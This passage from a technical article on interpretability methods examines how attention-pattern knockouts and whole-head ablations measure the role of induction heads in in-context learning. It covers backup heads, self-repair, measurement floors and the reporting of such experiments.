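At $\alpha = 0$ this is the knockout, and at $\alpha = 1$ the unmodified head. Values in between weaken the edges, and values above 1 strengthen them. In the notation used for the block, the formula becomes

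$$o(\alpha) = \big[\alpha m\,\bar v_B + (1-\alpha m)\,\bar v_R\big]\,W_O$$

The output is therefore what the head would produce if it gave the target edges a share $\alpha m$ of its attention instead of $m$. With $m = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 3$, that share is 0.6. Once $\alpha m$ exceeds 1, the weight on the remaining tokens turns negative and the head subtracts their content, which ordinary attention cannot do. An induction head that puts 0.94 of its attention on its target reaches that point at $\alpha \approx 1.06$, so amplification is a poor test for such heads. Weakening the edges avoids this problem because $\alpha m$ stays between 0 and $m$.

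The changes in binding strength, again in percent, were:

| $\alpha$ | Mistral, tuned | Gemma, tuned | Nemo, tuned | Llama, tuned | Llama, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −23 | −13 | −12 | −16 | −14 |
| 0.5 | −9 | −5 | −6 | −5 | −5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +8 | +5 | +8 | +2 | +9 |
| 3 | +9 | +7 | +11 | −2 | +2 |

For $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, every model responds gradually, which makes it less likely that the knockout worked only because such an extreme edit broke something. Above 1, binding keeps rising in the tuned versions of Mistral, Gemma and Nemo. In the tuned Llama it rises and then falls, and at $\alpha = 3$ it is weaker than with no intervention.

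Floro and Benedetto suggest that Llama's two heads do more to retrieve the cultural association than to apply it in a decision, and that much of the binding signal travels by paths their search missed. Negative weights are another possible cause, and the two heads' attention shares would show whether $\alpha = 3$ takes them past the limit. Either way, the anomaly concerns amplification and doesn't undermine the knockout result.

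### Removing the wrong part of a head

A comparison with whole-head ablation depends on the code removing the right heads. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) audited an existing program for GPT-2 small and found that it did not remove the right heads.

GPT-2's code joins the weighted sums from a layer's 12 heads into one vector of 768 numbers, 64 per head, and returns that vector multiplied by the output projection. To remove the first head, the program set the first 64 numbers of the returned vector to zero. The projection had already mixed the heads, so those 64 numbers contained contributions from all 12. Zeroing them removes a small part of every head's output and leaves most of the first head's output in place. The correct edit zeroes the first 64 numbers of the vector before it is multiplied by the projection.

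Huang compared both edits on a copying task. Each prompt contained four random words and a full stop, then repeated the first three words, and the model had to produce the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured with the two edits correlated at only 0.057. The two edits shared none of their five most important heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001, and the top five heads again did not overlap.

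The fault doesn't affect a knockout, which changes the attention scores before the heads' outputs are mixed, but it would invalidate the comparison because the knockout would act on the chosen heads while the ablation acted on part of every head's output. A quick check is to compute what the head adds to the layer's output (its weighted sum multiplied by its own part of the projection) and subtract it from the normal output. The ablation should give the same result.

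### Floors, ceilings and log-probabilities

A damaging edit can look harmless if the measure doesn't detect the damage. GPT-2 small got 0.0 percent of a set of simple additions right, so no edit can lower its accuracy on them. It got 99.5 percent of Huang's copying prompts right, and an edit lowers that accuracy only if the right word stops being the model's first choice.

The log-probability of the right answer still changes in both cases. In the copying task it averaged −0.83, or a probability of about 0.44. Removing one of the five most important heads lowered it by 0.41 on average, to a probability of about 0.29. A word with a probability of 0.29 can easily remain the model's first choice, so accuracy might not change even when the probability of the right answer falls by a third.

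In a task with two equally common labels, guessing gives 50 percent accuracy, so that is the practical floor. A model that starts at 55 percent has only 5 points to lose, while one that starts at 95 percent has 45. Drops in accuracy are therefore hard to compare between models or tasks with different starting points.

In label tasks, the log-probability of the right answer can fall even when a knockout leaves the choice between labels unchanged. Suppose the right answer is "Foo", and a knockout cuts its probability from 0.6 to 0.06 and that of "Bar" from 0.3 to 0.03. The log-probability of "Foo" falls by 2.3, but "Foo" is still twice as likely as "Bar". The model has lost the information that the answer should be a label, but not the information about which label fits. The difference between the two labels' logits measures only the choice between them, so it is worth reporting alongside the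 log-probability.

Duplicate evidence can also hide the effect of a knockout. When names and descriptions agreed in *Deneb-Vritra*, accuracy was 90.3 percent normally, 90.0 percent with attention to the names blocked in layers 14 to 17, and 88.4 percent with attention to the descriptions blocked. Only prompts in which the two conflicted showed how much the names mattered. Similarly, a model that can't access the examples in its prompt may still label film reviews as positive or negative from its training. Arbitrary labels such as "Foo" and "Bar" prevent this.

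### Unrelated tasks and prompts without examples

Huang selected five heads on half of the copying prompts and tested them on the other half. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.051 for heads drawn from the same layers. None of 1,000 random groups or 1,000 groups matched by layer reached 0.412. Having a larger effect than random heads doesn't show that the chosen heads are specific to a task.

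However, removing the same heads also lowered the log-probability of the right answers in the addition task, by about 0.27 on average. The difference between the two tasks, 0.139, was larger than in most random groups, but not convincingly so ($p = 0.078$). Huang then repeated the experiment with 500 prompts per task, having committed to report the result whatever it was. Removing the heads again damaged copying far more than removing random groups, but the difference between the tasks shrank to 0.056 ($p = 0.274$). In DistilGPT2, the selected heads did pass the specificity test ($p = 0.001$).

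Huang does not claim that the five heads in GPT-2 perform induction. Three of them cannot do so in the usual way, because they are in the first layer and have no previous-token head before them. A head can therefore matter for a copying task, and pass every comparison with random heads, without being an induction head.

Huang scores each random group by averaging effects already measured one head at a time, so 1,000 draws take almost no extra computation. However, these averages don't measure the effect of removing several heads at once. A test that removes 31 heads together has to remove each random group of 31 together as well.

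An unrelated task is a useful control only if the intervention could lower accuracy on it. Floro and Benedetto tested their attention heads on neutral questions, such as who should speak about cryptocurrency trading, where the right answer is always "either". In the four instruction-tuned models, the knockout lowered accuracy on cultural questions by 2.2 to 4.5 points and raised it on neutral ones by 0.1 to 1.2 points. But the knockout also makes the models more likely to answer "either", so neutral accuracy would not have fallen even if the heads supported any choice between two people, rather than only cultural ones.

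Kadir and Sonntag had a similar problem with their first control, which used photographs that showed none of the answer options. Performance could fall only slightly when the heads could no longer attend to the image. They added questions that the model could answer from the text alone. To confirm that performance on these questions could fall, they blocked attention to the text in groups of heads chosen to cause general damage, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.23 to 0.78. For an induction test, factual questions that the model answers well from training would be a reasonable control, provided the text repeats enough words for the rule to block some edges.

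Comparing accuracy with and without the examples shows how much they help. If accuracy is 90 percent with them, 60 percent without them and 75 percent after the knockout, the knockout removed half of their benefit. Removing whole heads when the prompt has no examples shows whether those heads also help with the bare question. The knockout can't show this, because "fig panda:" on its own has no earlier fruit, animal or colon to match, so the rule blocks nothing and the prediction cannot change.

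Accuracy without examples is a poor baseline when the labels are arbitrary, because the model has no way of knowing the possible answers. A better baseline is accuracy on a prompt whose examples have randomly assigned labels, like the prompts suggested earlier for averaging a head's output.

### What to report

Writing down the expected results before an experiment makes it harder to explain away a surprise afterwards. Khan, Akhil P and Shaik did this for twelve predictions, and nine of them failed, including the one about which layers read the names. Besides its predictions, a report of an induction knockout should include:

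1. The recipe for the prefix-matching score, the list of heads, the rule for similar tokens and the number of edges it blocks per prompt.
2. The share of attention on the blocked edges, for each head and type of query position.
3. The results of the knockout, value zeroing and whole-head ablation, with the substitute used for the removed heads.
4. The full spread of results for random heads from the same layers, with at least 20 random groups for every comparison in the study, so that a p-value can survive correction.
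5. The results of blocking other edges in the chosen heads, matched in number and attention where possible, and of shuffling the attention where not.
6. The results on an unrelated task that the intervention could have harmed, and on prompts with random labels or no examples.
7. Accuracy, logit difference and log-probability before and after each edit, with separate counts of answers lost and gained.
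8. Confirmation that the prompts used to choose the heads were different from those used to test them.

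## What the test found in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B

Crosbie and Shutova found that blocking the induction pattern in the top 3 percent of heads lowered accuracy by 5 to 40 percentage points in every task they tried. In Llama-3-8B, blocking the pattern generally lowered accuracy less than removing the same heads did, but in InternLM2-20B it lowered accuracy more. Both models and the first version of the paper date from 2024. The paper appeared in April 2025 in the Findings of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference.

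### The tasks and the runs

Three of the tasks use letters. The pattern in Repetition is a pair of letters that appears twice ("X H X H"), and in Recursion it is one letter followed by copies of another ("V D D D"). In Centre-embedding, it is five letters that mirror each other around the middle ("X B V B X"). Sequences with the task's pattern have the label "Foo" and random sequences have the label "Bar". Each task has 500 sequences, half with each label.

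The word tasks use pairs of words that rarely appear together in ordinary text, so that the model has to rely on the prompt. WordSeq 1 contrasts fruit-animal pairs with furniture-profession pairs, and WordSeq 2 contrasts vegetable-vehicle pairs with body part-instrument pairs. Each task has 512 pairs. A four-way version of each also crosses the categories, so that "papaya writer" is labeled "Res" and "ottoman zebra" is labeled "Mur", for 1,024 pairs in all. The prompts contain 5 or 10 examples in the two-label tasks and 20 in the four-way tasks, with the labels as balanced as the number of examples allows.

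The evaluation program compares only the possible labels and takes the one with the highest log-probability as the model's answer. A head that raises the log-probabilities of all the labels equally therefore can't affect accuracy.

Every accuracy is an average over three random selections of examples. Each random-head result is an average over nine runs, with three groups of heads for each selection. With only three groups, the p-value from the formula given earlier can't go below 0.25, so the evidence comes from the size of the gaps rather than from a significance test.

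In the main experiments, Crosbie and Shutova removed heads by replacing each head's output with its mean output on MNLI text, and drew the random heads from the same layers as the chosen ones. Their appendix repeats the experiments, replacing the output with zero and drawing the random heads from any layer except the last. The knockout figures are identical in both sets because a knockout needs no replacement output. The appendix therefore shows how far the comparison depends on how the heads are removed.

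### The drops in accuracy

The table gives the drops for the top 3 percent of heads with ten examples, in percentage points:

| Model and task | Unmodified accuracy | Whole heads, mean | Whole heads, zero | Pattern only | Random heads, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Repetition | 91.3 | 39.8 | 37.0 | 32.6 | 0.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, WordSeq 1 (binary) | 99.4 | 30.0 | 20.2 | 17.2 | 1.5 |
| InternLM2-20B, Repetition | 88.1 | 15.6 | 19.4 | 26.9 | 4.0 |
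| InternLM2-20B, WordSeq 1 (binary) | 95.6 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 12.3 | 0.0 |

Ablating the induction heads lowered scores far more than ablating random heads. Results for random heads were similar in InternLM2-20B, where mean ablation lowered the Repetition score by 4.0 points and raised the WordSeq 1 score by 0.7. The largest drop from random heads was in Llama's four-way version of WordSeq 2, where replacing them with their means lowered the score by 12.7 points, compared with 39.0 for the induction heads.

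Blocking the pattern in only the top 1 percent of heads affected the tasks very unevenly. In Llama, with ten examples, blocking those ten or so heads lowered the score by 26.0 points in Repetition but only 2.1 in WordSeq 1. Blocking about 31 heads increased the WordSeq 1 loss to 17.2 points. With five examples, blocking just the smaller group lowered the WordSeq 1 score by 11.3 points. So Llama could label word pairs almost perfectly without the induction pattern in its ten or so highest-scoring heads, as long as it had enough examples. Other heads presumably did the same lookup.

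*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) suggests that this kind of backup is common. It removed the five strongest induction heads in each of several models and measured the effect on the models' gain in predicting a block of random tokens the second time it appeared. The removal eliminated between 3.6 and 63.7 percent of that gain. In Pythia-2.8B, removing a cluster of 443 heads in which induction heads concentrate eliminated 97.1 percent, while removing the same number of other heads eliminated 2.9 percent. A cluster that large (over two fifths of the model's heads) surely does more than induction, but the result shows how misleading a small drop from removing a handful of heads could be.

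### Why the ratio is not a share of the heads' work

It is tempting to divide the knockout's drop by the whole-head drop and call the result the part of the heads' work that is induction. In Llama's WordSeq 1, that would be 17.2 out of 30.0, or 57 percent. The same calculation gives 172 percent for Repetition in InternLM2-20B, and no part of a head's work can exceed the whole. Here are the ratios for the top 3 percent of heads, in percent, with ten examples in the binary tasks and twenty in the four-way tasks:

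| Task | Llama, mean | Llama, zero | InternLM2, mean | InternLM2, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 82 | 88 | 172 | 139 |
| WordSeq 1 (binary) | 57 | 85 | 189 | 124 |
| WordSeq 2 (binary) | 57 | 82 | 251 | 251 |
| WordSeq 1 (four-way) | 88 | 99 | 111 | 100 |
| WordSeq 2 (four-way) | 87 | 97 | 129 | 120 |

Much of the variation comes from what replaces the heads' output. For Llama on WordSeq 1, the gap between removing the heads and blocking their induction pattern is 12.8 points when the replacement is the mean and only 3.0 when it is zero. About three quarters of the heads' apparent non-induction contribution therefore came from replacing their output with averages from unrelated sentences.

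InternLM2-20B usually showed the opposite pattern, with the mean doing less damage than zero. The main experiments therefore exaggerate the contrast between the two models. The choice of substitute also mattered less for the smaller group of heads. For InternLM2's top 1 percent, the mean and zero results differ by at most 1.7 points in all twelve conditions, while for the top 3 percent they differ by up to 4.0. This is roughly what one would expect if the highest-scoring heads contribute little on ordinary text and the weaker ones have other functions there.

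The ratio can also come close to 100 percent when both interventions reduce accuracy to about the level of guessing. In Centre-embedding with ten examples, Llama's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 50.3 percent when the top 3 percent of heads output zero, and to 52.3 percent when only their pattern was removed. Guessing would give about the same accuracy, so the measure could hardly have detected the loss of any other useful information in those heads.

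Accuracy can fall further in the four-way tasks, because guessing gives 25 percent. In WordSeq 1, Llama's accuracy fell from 78.3 percent to 44.8 percent with the heads set to zero and to 45.2 percent with the pattern blocked. InternLM2-20B's fell from 77.3 percent to 37.3 and 37.4 percent. These near-matches are the best evidence in the paper that the unblocked edges of these heads contribute little. A count of which labels the models confused would strengthen this evidence, because two edits could give the same accuracy by spoiling different words. A model that could still use one word of each pair would narrow the answer to two labels and score about 50 percent, whichever word it was.

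### When blocking hurts more than removing

In InternLM2-20B, the knockout did more damage than mean ablation in all 24 conditions, counting both group sizes, and more than zero ablation in 23 of them. The exception was a difference of 0.1 points. Some of the gaps are small. At 70 percent accuracy on 500 sequences, sampling error is about 2 points, although comparing results on the same prompts can be more precise. The conditions also share the same heads, so their results are not independent. Still, the gaps between the knockout and zero ablation of 7.5 points in Repetition and 9.0 in Recursion look real.

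Crosbie and Shutova take the larger drop as a sign that the heads are "dependent on their specific operational patterns". That dependence would explain why blocking the induction pattern does as much harm as removing the heads, but not why it does more, since removing a head also removes its pattern. For blocking to do more harm, the head's remaining output must hurt the model's predictions more than the output substituted for a removed head would.

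The rival explanation is that the redirected attention causes the extra harm, since it can amplify a contribution that favors the wrong label, as in the four-key example. Another possibility is that some unblocked edges favor the wrong label even at their normal weight, but the lookup of the right label outweighs them in the intact head.

Value zeroing on the same edges would distinguish between these two possibilities. In InternLM2's Repetition task, the knockout lowered performance by 26.9 points, and zeroing the whole heads lowered it by 19.4. If value zeroing also lowered it by about 19.4, the knockout's extra 7.5-point drop would come from the redirected attention. If value zeroing lowered it by about 26.9, the unblocked edges would be harmful at their ordinary strength. A result in between would mean both contribute.

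Measuring attention before and after the block, weighted by value-vector length as Feucht and colleagues do, would also show whether the freed attention goes to a sink or to tokens with real content. The two models may differ in this respect, which would explain why blocking is worse than removing the heads in one model but not in the other. Crosbie and Shutova report neither value zeroing nor the heads' attention shares, so this explanation remains a guess.

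The same measurements matter for Llama, though its results look tidier. In all twelve conditions, the knockout of the top 3 percent fell 0.2 to 4.4 points short of full removal by zero ablation. This close match could mean that the unblocked edges do nothing, or that they supply useful information while the redirected attention does about as much harm, so the two effects cancel.

### Induction or any reading of labels

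The experiments lack a control for the choice of edges. Crosbie and Shutova removed random heads entirely, but they did not block the induction pattern in random heads or block other edges in the induction heads. Their comparison therefore shows that the chosen heads matter more than random ones, but not that the blocked edges matter more than other edges in the same heads.

This gap matters most at the final colon, where the model predicts its answer. The block there stops the selected heads from attending to any earlier label, whatever function that attention serves.

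Matching only the colon would not lead a head to favor one label over another, so a head that does must also use information about which examples resemble the query. Crosbie and Shutova interpret the top Llama head's tendency to favor the correct label as fuzzy induction, in which the head matches the kind of words before the colon as well as the colon itself.

Two other accounts that they cite would also require the final colon to attend to earlier labels. Lean Wang and colleagues (2023) observed that labels gather information about their examples in early layers and then pass it on to the final prediction. Yu and Ananiadou (2024) identified heads that compare the query with each example and select the labels of the most similar ones. An induction head finds a label through information about the token just before it, while on Wang and colleagues' account the label's own vector already summarizes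 the whole example. A knockout blocks attention edges by position, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

In the letter tasks, the knockout doesn't block lookups between letters, so the 32.6-point drop in Llama's Repetition task is weak evidence about those lookups. In the word tasks, the knockout removes both the edges between words and the label edges, so the 17.2-point drop in WordSeq 1 can't be attributed to either set alone.

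Blocking parts of the set separately would help show which lookups the result depends on, though not how a head finds the right label. If blocking only the edges from the final colon caused nearly all of the 17.2-point drop, the lookups between words would seem to add little. If it caused a drop of only a few points, the word lookups or the label lookups within earlier examples would have to matter. Blocking the word edges while leaving every label edge open would then distinguish between those two.

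### Ordinary classification tasks

Crosbie and Shutova also removed whole heads while the models did seven ordinary language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews. They measured the benefit of examples as accuracy with ten examples minus accuracy with none. On SUBJ, where the model judges whether a sentence expresses an opinion, examples raised Llama's accuracy by 22.1 points. Removing the top 1 percent of heads cut this gain to 8.0 points, a fall of 64 percent, while removing random heads cut it by 12 percent.

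Such percentages can be misleading when the benefit is small. On the film reviews, the benefit fell by 113 percent, but it had been only 2.2 points, because Llama already classified 92.4 percent of reviews correctly without examples. The abstract's general claim that removal brings performance close to the level without examples is too strong. On WIC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, Llama kept 5.8 of the 10.2 points it had gained from examples.

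Replacing the natural labels with "Foo" and "Bar" gave a clearer test. Removing the top 1 percent of heads cut Llama's accuracy on film reviews from 94.0 to 70.7 percent, while removing random heads cut it only to 93.0 percent. Removing the top heads from InternLM2-20B hardly changed its accuracy on the same reviews, from 94.1 to 93.4 percent, but cut its accuracy on RTE, where the model judges whether one text supports another, from 80.1 to 61.7 percent. The importance of these heads thus varies a lot between tasks and models. None of the seven tasks included a pattern-specific knockout, so these results can't be attributed to the induction lookup.

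### Where the text and the tables disagree

It is safer to quote the paper's figures from its tables than from its text. For the binary word tasks with ten examples, the text reports that removing induction heads lowered Llama's accuracy by up to 18.3 percent, but the table for the main experiments gives a drop of 32.2 points, in WordSeq 2. The 18.3 in the same row is the drop from blocking the pattern. An earlier version of the paper used zero ablation and gave 22.2 in the text, which matches its table. The wrong number probably entered the text when the comparison changed from zero to mean ablation.

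This error matters because a reader who took 18.3 as the whole-head drop and compared it with the knockout's 18.3 would conclude that blocking the pattern did as much damage as removing the heads. In that condition, the knockout's drop was actually 57 percent of the whole-head drop with mean ablation and 82 percent with zero ablation.

The discussion of the knockout also refers to the zero-ablation table, although its statements fit the mean-ablation table. It gives 4.1 points as the largest gap between the InternLM2 knockout of the top 1 percent and full removal, which is the mean-ablation figure; the zero-ablation figure is 4.7. The knockout is also described as notably less damaging in Llama's binary word tasks with ten examples, where the gap is 13 or 14 points with mean ablation but only 3 or 4 with zero ablation. One caption gives accuracy without examples as about 50 percent in all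 tasks, which is the chance level for two labels but not for four.

### The acknowledged limits and later studies

Crosbie and Shutova name two main limits of their study. They chose the heads by prefix-matching score, which is only a proxy for the induction mechanism, and they ran the knockout only on abstract tasks. They also note that disabling one process can't show that it is the only one behind in-context learning. In their title, they call induction heads "an essential mechanism", which allows for other mechanisms also being essential.

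No published study seems to have repeated the pattern-specific knockout on newer models. The closest later studies removed whole heads. Bajaj and colleagues excluded the 300 highest-scoring heads from their random groups, which makes the contrast cleaner. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) used models with up to 1 billion parameters and zeroed the outputs of the top 2 percent of heads in each layer.

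*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), a study of Llama-3.1-8B, shows why results for each label would be valuable. With ten examples, it reported results separately for inputs with and without a pattern. Removing one induction head had little effect on the inputs with a pattern, while removing more than three left the model practically unable to detect the patterns. Results on the other inputs showed no clear trend. Overall accuracy can hide such a difference, because a model that answered "Bar" to every letter sequence would score 50 percent, the same as one that guessed at random.

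The most recent comparison also limits how much of in-context learning can be attributed to induction. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) removed induction heads and function-vector heads from three models: an ordinary model, a grown model that gained layers during training, and a looped model that runs the same layers repeatedly. Across 19 tasks, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did in all three models. Removing induction heads did more to reduce how much the models' predictions improved later in a long text. Removing a larger fraction of the induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one, so the importance of these heads can depend on how a model is built.

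## What a large, small or missing effect means

A researcher who runs the knockout and the whole-head ablation on the same heads will get one of four outcomes. Each leaves several explanations open:

| Outcome | Explanations that remain | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Both hurt | The task needs the induction lookup; the heads use the same tokens for another purpose; redirected attention does the damage | Value zeroing on the same edges, then blocking other edges in the same heads |
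| Only whole-head ablation hurts | The heads help through other edges; the rule missed some of their lookups; the remaining tokens hold the same content; the substitute output does harm; the mask had no effect | The attention weights after the block, then the share on the blocked edges before it, then a different substitute |
| Only the knockout hurts | Redirected attention favors the wrong answer; the lookup normally offsets harmful edges in the same heads; the substitute provides what the lookup did | Value zeroing, then zero ablation if the substitute was a mean |
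| Neither hurts | The task doesn't use these heads; other heads do the same lookup; later layers make up for the loss; the measure can't detect it | Log-probability and logit difference, then a larger group of heads |

When both edits lower accuracy by the same amount, it helps to compare which prompts each edit causes the model to get wrong. If each lowers accuracy from 90 to 70 percent, each makes the model fail on 20 more prompts in every hundred. These should be mostly the same prompts if the lookup is all that the heads contribute. Two unrelated edits would share only four or five by chance.

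When ablating whole heads hurts performance but blocking the chosen edges does not, the share of the heads' attention on those edges helps explain why. If the share was small, the knockout removed almost nothing, so either the heads help in some other way or the rule picked the wrong edges. If the share was large, the heads did make the lookup, but either the remaining tokens held the same content or later layers did not use it.

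A knockout can hurt performance even when removing the whole head does not. Suppose the lookup adds 1.0 to the logit difference in favor of the right label, and the head's other edges subtract 1.0. The head's net contribution is zero, so zeroing its output changes nothing. Value zeroing on the lookup removes only the positive part, which leaves the head contributing −1.0.

If neither edit hurts performance, we would still need much more evidence to conclude that the model doesn't use induction for the task, because redundant heads or later layers can hide the damage.

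### Two heads that do the same lookup

Suppose heads A and B both attend from the final colon to "Foo", and each adds 1 along the same direction of the residual stream. A later MLP layer turns their sum $s$ into $3\min(s,1)$ units of logit difference in favor of "Foo". (Two ReLU neurons can do this, since $\min(s,1) = \operatorname{ReLU}(s) - \operatorname{ReLU}(s-1)$ when $s \ge 0$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0.) The rest of the model contributes 1 unit in favor of "Bar".

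| Lookup blocked in | $s$ | Logit difference | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither head | 2 | 2 | Foo |
| A | 1 | 2 | Foo |
| B | 1 | 2 | Foo |
| Both | 0 | −1 | Bar |

Blocking either head alone changes nothing, not even the log-probability, but blocking both removes the behavior. Philosophers call this overdetermination, where an effect has two causes and each is sufficient without the other. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that such cases are rare in everyday life but very common in neural networks, so testing one component at a time will systematically miss causes.

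Accuracy can hide redundancy even without the MLP layer. If each head added 2 directly to the logit difference, the four rows would be 3, 1, 1 and −1. The answers would be the same as before, but the logit difference would show the effect of each head.

A related case, preemption, is harder to detect. Suppose B writes its 1 only when A's output is missing. The logit differences in the table stay the same, but B does nothing in the unmodified model, so measuring its normal output would not reveal its backup role either.

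*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves a general version of the problem. Damaging parts of a normal run cannot find every member of a redundant set, but restoring parts of a damaged run can. In an induction test, restoring means blocking the pattern in all the chosen heads and then unblocking one head at a time. In the example, unblocking either head alone brings the logit difference back from −1 to 2. However, restoring misses components that work only together. Copying by induction needs both a previous-token head and an induction head, so restoring one while the other is still missing does not bring back the copying.

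*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model must choose between "Mary" and "John". Three "name-mover" heads help write the right name. Removing all three changes the logit difference between the two names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight known backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

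To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measure how much each remaining head's importance grows after they remove the first set, $\mathcal S$:

$$\operatorname{comp}_u(\mathcal S) = \mathcal E\big(z_{\mathcal S} - z_{\mathcal S\cup\{u\}}\big) - \mathcal E\big(z_{\emptyset} - z_{\{u\}}\big)$$

Here $z_M$ is the model's vector of logits after removing the heads in $M$. $\mathcal E$ is the variance across the vocabulary of the change in logits, with each token weighted by its normal probability, averaged over prompts. A head scores zero if it matters equally in both conditions and high if it is a dormant backup.

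A known backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent using the best score computed from the unmodified model. The result depended on which heads were removed. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, matched for damage and depth, the figure fell from 94 to 40 percent, no better than chance.

The same procedure would suit an induction knockout that had no effect. The researcher blocks the pattern in the first group of heads, then measures the added effect of blocking it in each remaining head. If the first group has 31 heads, Llama-3-8B has 993 others, so this takes about 2,000 runs per batch of prompts. Blocking one remaining head at a time still won't reveal two backup heads that can each replace the other.

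### Later layers that make up for the loss

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named this phenomenon in *The Hydra Effect*. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one attention layer at the last position with its output on another prompt. They then compared the layer's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the logit of the favored token, with the total effect of removing it, which includes the resulting changes in later layers.

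The total effect of removing a layer was usually smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer might also disrupt later ones. When the removed layer had strongly supported the favored token, a later attention layer often supported it more than before. Late MLP layers, which normally push the favored token's logit down, pushed it down less.

These responses were strongest at middle layers, where they restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a straight-line fit predicting the response from the direct effect explained 92 percent of the variance. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, caused these responses. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out because the model they studied was trained without dropout.

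An induction test removes heads rather than whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads in several model families, mostly on ordinary training text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is removed, minus the change in that head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3.

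Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete, and the amount varied greatly from token to token for the same head. On some tokens it exceeded what the head had contributed, so removing the head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda point out that partial repair usually doesn't hide an important component, because a few components matter far more than the rest and still stand out after losing a large fraction of their measured effect.

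Part of the repair involves no other head or neuron. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream usually shortens it, and the division then amplifies what remains. If $S'$ is the new factor and nothing else changes, the correct token's logit $\ell$ changes by

$$\Delta \ell = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\ell + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

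where $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Take a logit of 10, a head that contributes 0.5 and a stream that shrinks enough to make $S/S'$ equal 1.02. The logit falls by only 0.31, so a 2 percent change in scale hides nearly two fifths of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect averages around 30 percent of a head's direct effect across many layers, though they call the figure a rough indication.

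This source of repair matters much less for the difference between two labels' logits. If that difference is 2 and the head contributes 0.5 of it, knocking out the head lowers the difference by 0.47 after the same change in scale. In models such as Llama, the final normalization multiplies all the logits by the same positive factor, so it can't change which label has the highest logit or hide a loss of accuracy.

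There is little evidence of self-repair for induction heads. Rushing and Nanda remark that induction and previous-token heads don't seem to be self-repaired, perhaps because models always need them, but they present this as an anecdotal observation. Even if they are right, several induction heads may still do the same lookup, as the Llama results on word pairs suggest.

### Repair or a standing counterweight?

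Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the apparent repair comes from components that counteract the removed one even when it is present. Suppose a head adds 3 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 2. If the head is removed, the neuron no longer subtracts anything, so the logit falls by only 1. An experimenter looking only at the neuron would see its contribution rise from −2 to 0 and might call this compensation, although the neuron follows the same rule as before.

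They tested the idea on four models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the signal that separated true from false. The experimenters varied this signal gradually, writing its strength as $\lambda$: 1 is normal, 0 removes the distinction and −1 gives the signal for the opposite answer. They measured how much each later component $r$ then contributed to the verdict:

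$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

A negative $\gamma_r$ means that the component opposes the signal, and a positive one means that it passes the signal on. Of the 81 components that could be tested, 68 had a reliable slope, 52 of them negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at two intermediate strengths fairly well. A backup that switched on only after the signal disappeared would instead give a flat line and then a jump. Renormalization explained at most 4.5 percent of the response in the cases checked, far less than in Rushing and Nanda's estimate, though the two figures measure different things.

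A small drop can hide a mechanism that the model normally uses, if a dormant backup takes over when the head is knocked out. But if another component always counteracts the head, as a standing counterweight does, the small drop is the true net loss, and the head's direct effect overstates its importance. On the task with "Mary" and "John" in GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues could test ten heads. Seven of them followed a straight line, and all seven opposed the signal, whereas Gong and colleagues describe the backups there as dormant.

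Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose outputs promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the ratio of opposing to supporting components may not hold elsewhere. None of their tasks tests few-shot induction, but the method is easy to apply there. A researcher can weaken the blocked edges in steps, as in the cultural-binding test, and plot what the other heads contribute at each step. A straight line suggests that those heads act as a counterweight, while a jump in the later steps suggests that they act as a backup.

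### Why a large effect does not identify the main mechanism

The effects of removing components separately add up to less than the effect of removing them together when the components are redundant, and to more when a task needs all of them at once. Copying by induction depends on both previous-token heads and induction heads, so removing either group could eliminate it, and each group would then seem to account for 100 percent of the behavior. A large effect shows that the model needs something the edit removed, but other parts may be just as necessary.

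Olsson and colleagues note that their ablations measure marginal effects, meaning the effect of removing one component while keeping the rest. If two heads do similar work and the final normalization rescales what remains, each head may look less important than it is. In models with MLP layers, in-context learning can also come from interactions between the MLPs and the heads, which makes the damage from removing a head harder to interpret. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the primary mechanism of in-context learning in small attention-only models, but call the evidence only suggestive for small models with MLPs.

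When a knockout covers every query position, most of the edges it blocks lie within the examples, so damage can also spread from earlier positions. McGrath and colleagues found that removing early attention layers had large total effects even though those layers had almost no direct effect on the answer. Rushing and Nanda call it "downstream breakage" when removing a helpful head makes later components perform worse. Some of Llama's highest-scoring induction heads are in layers 2 and 8, so knocking them out could affect many later layers.

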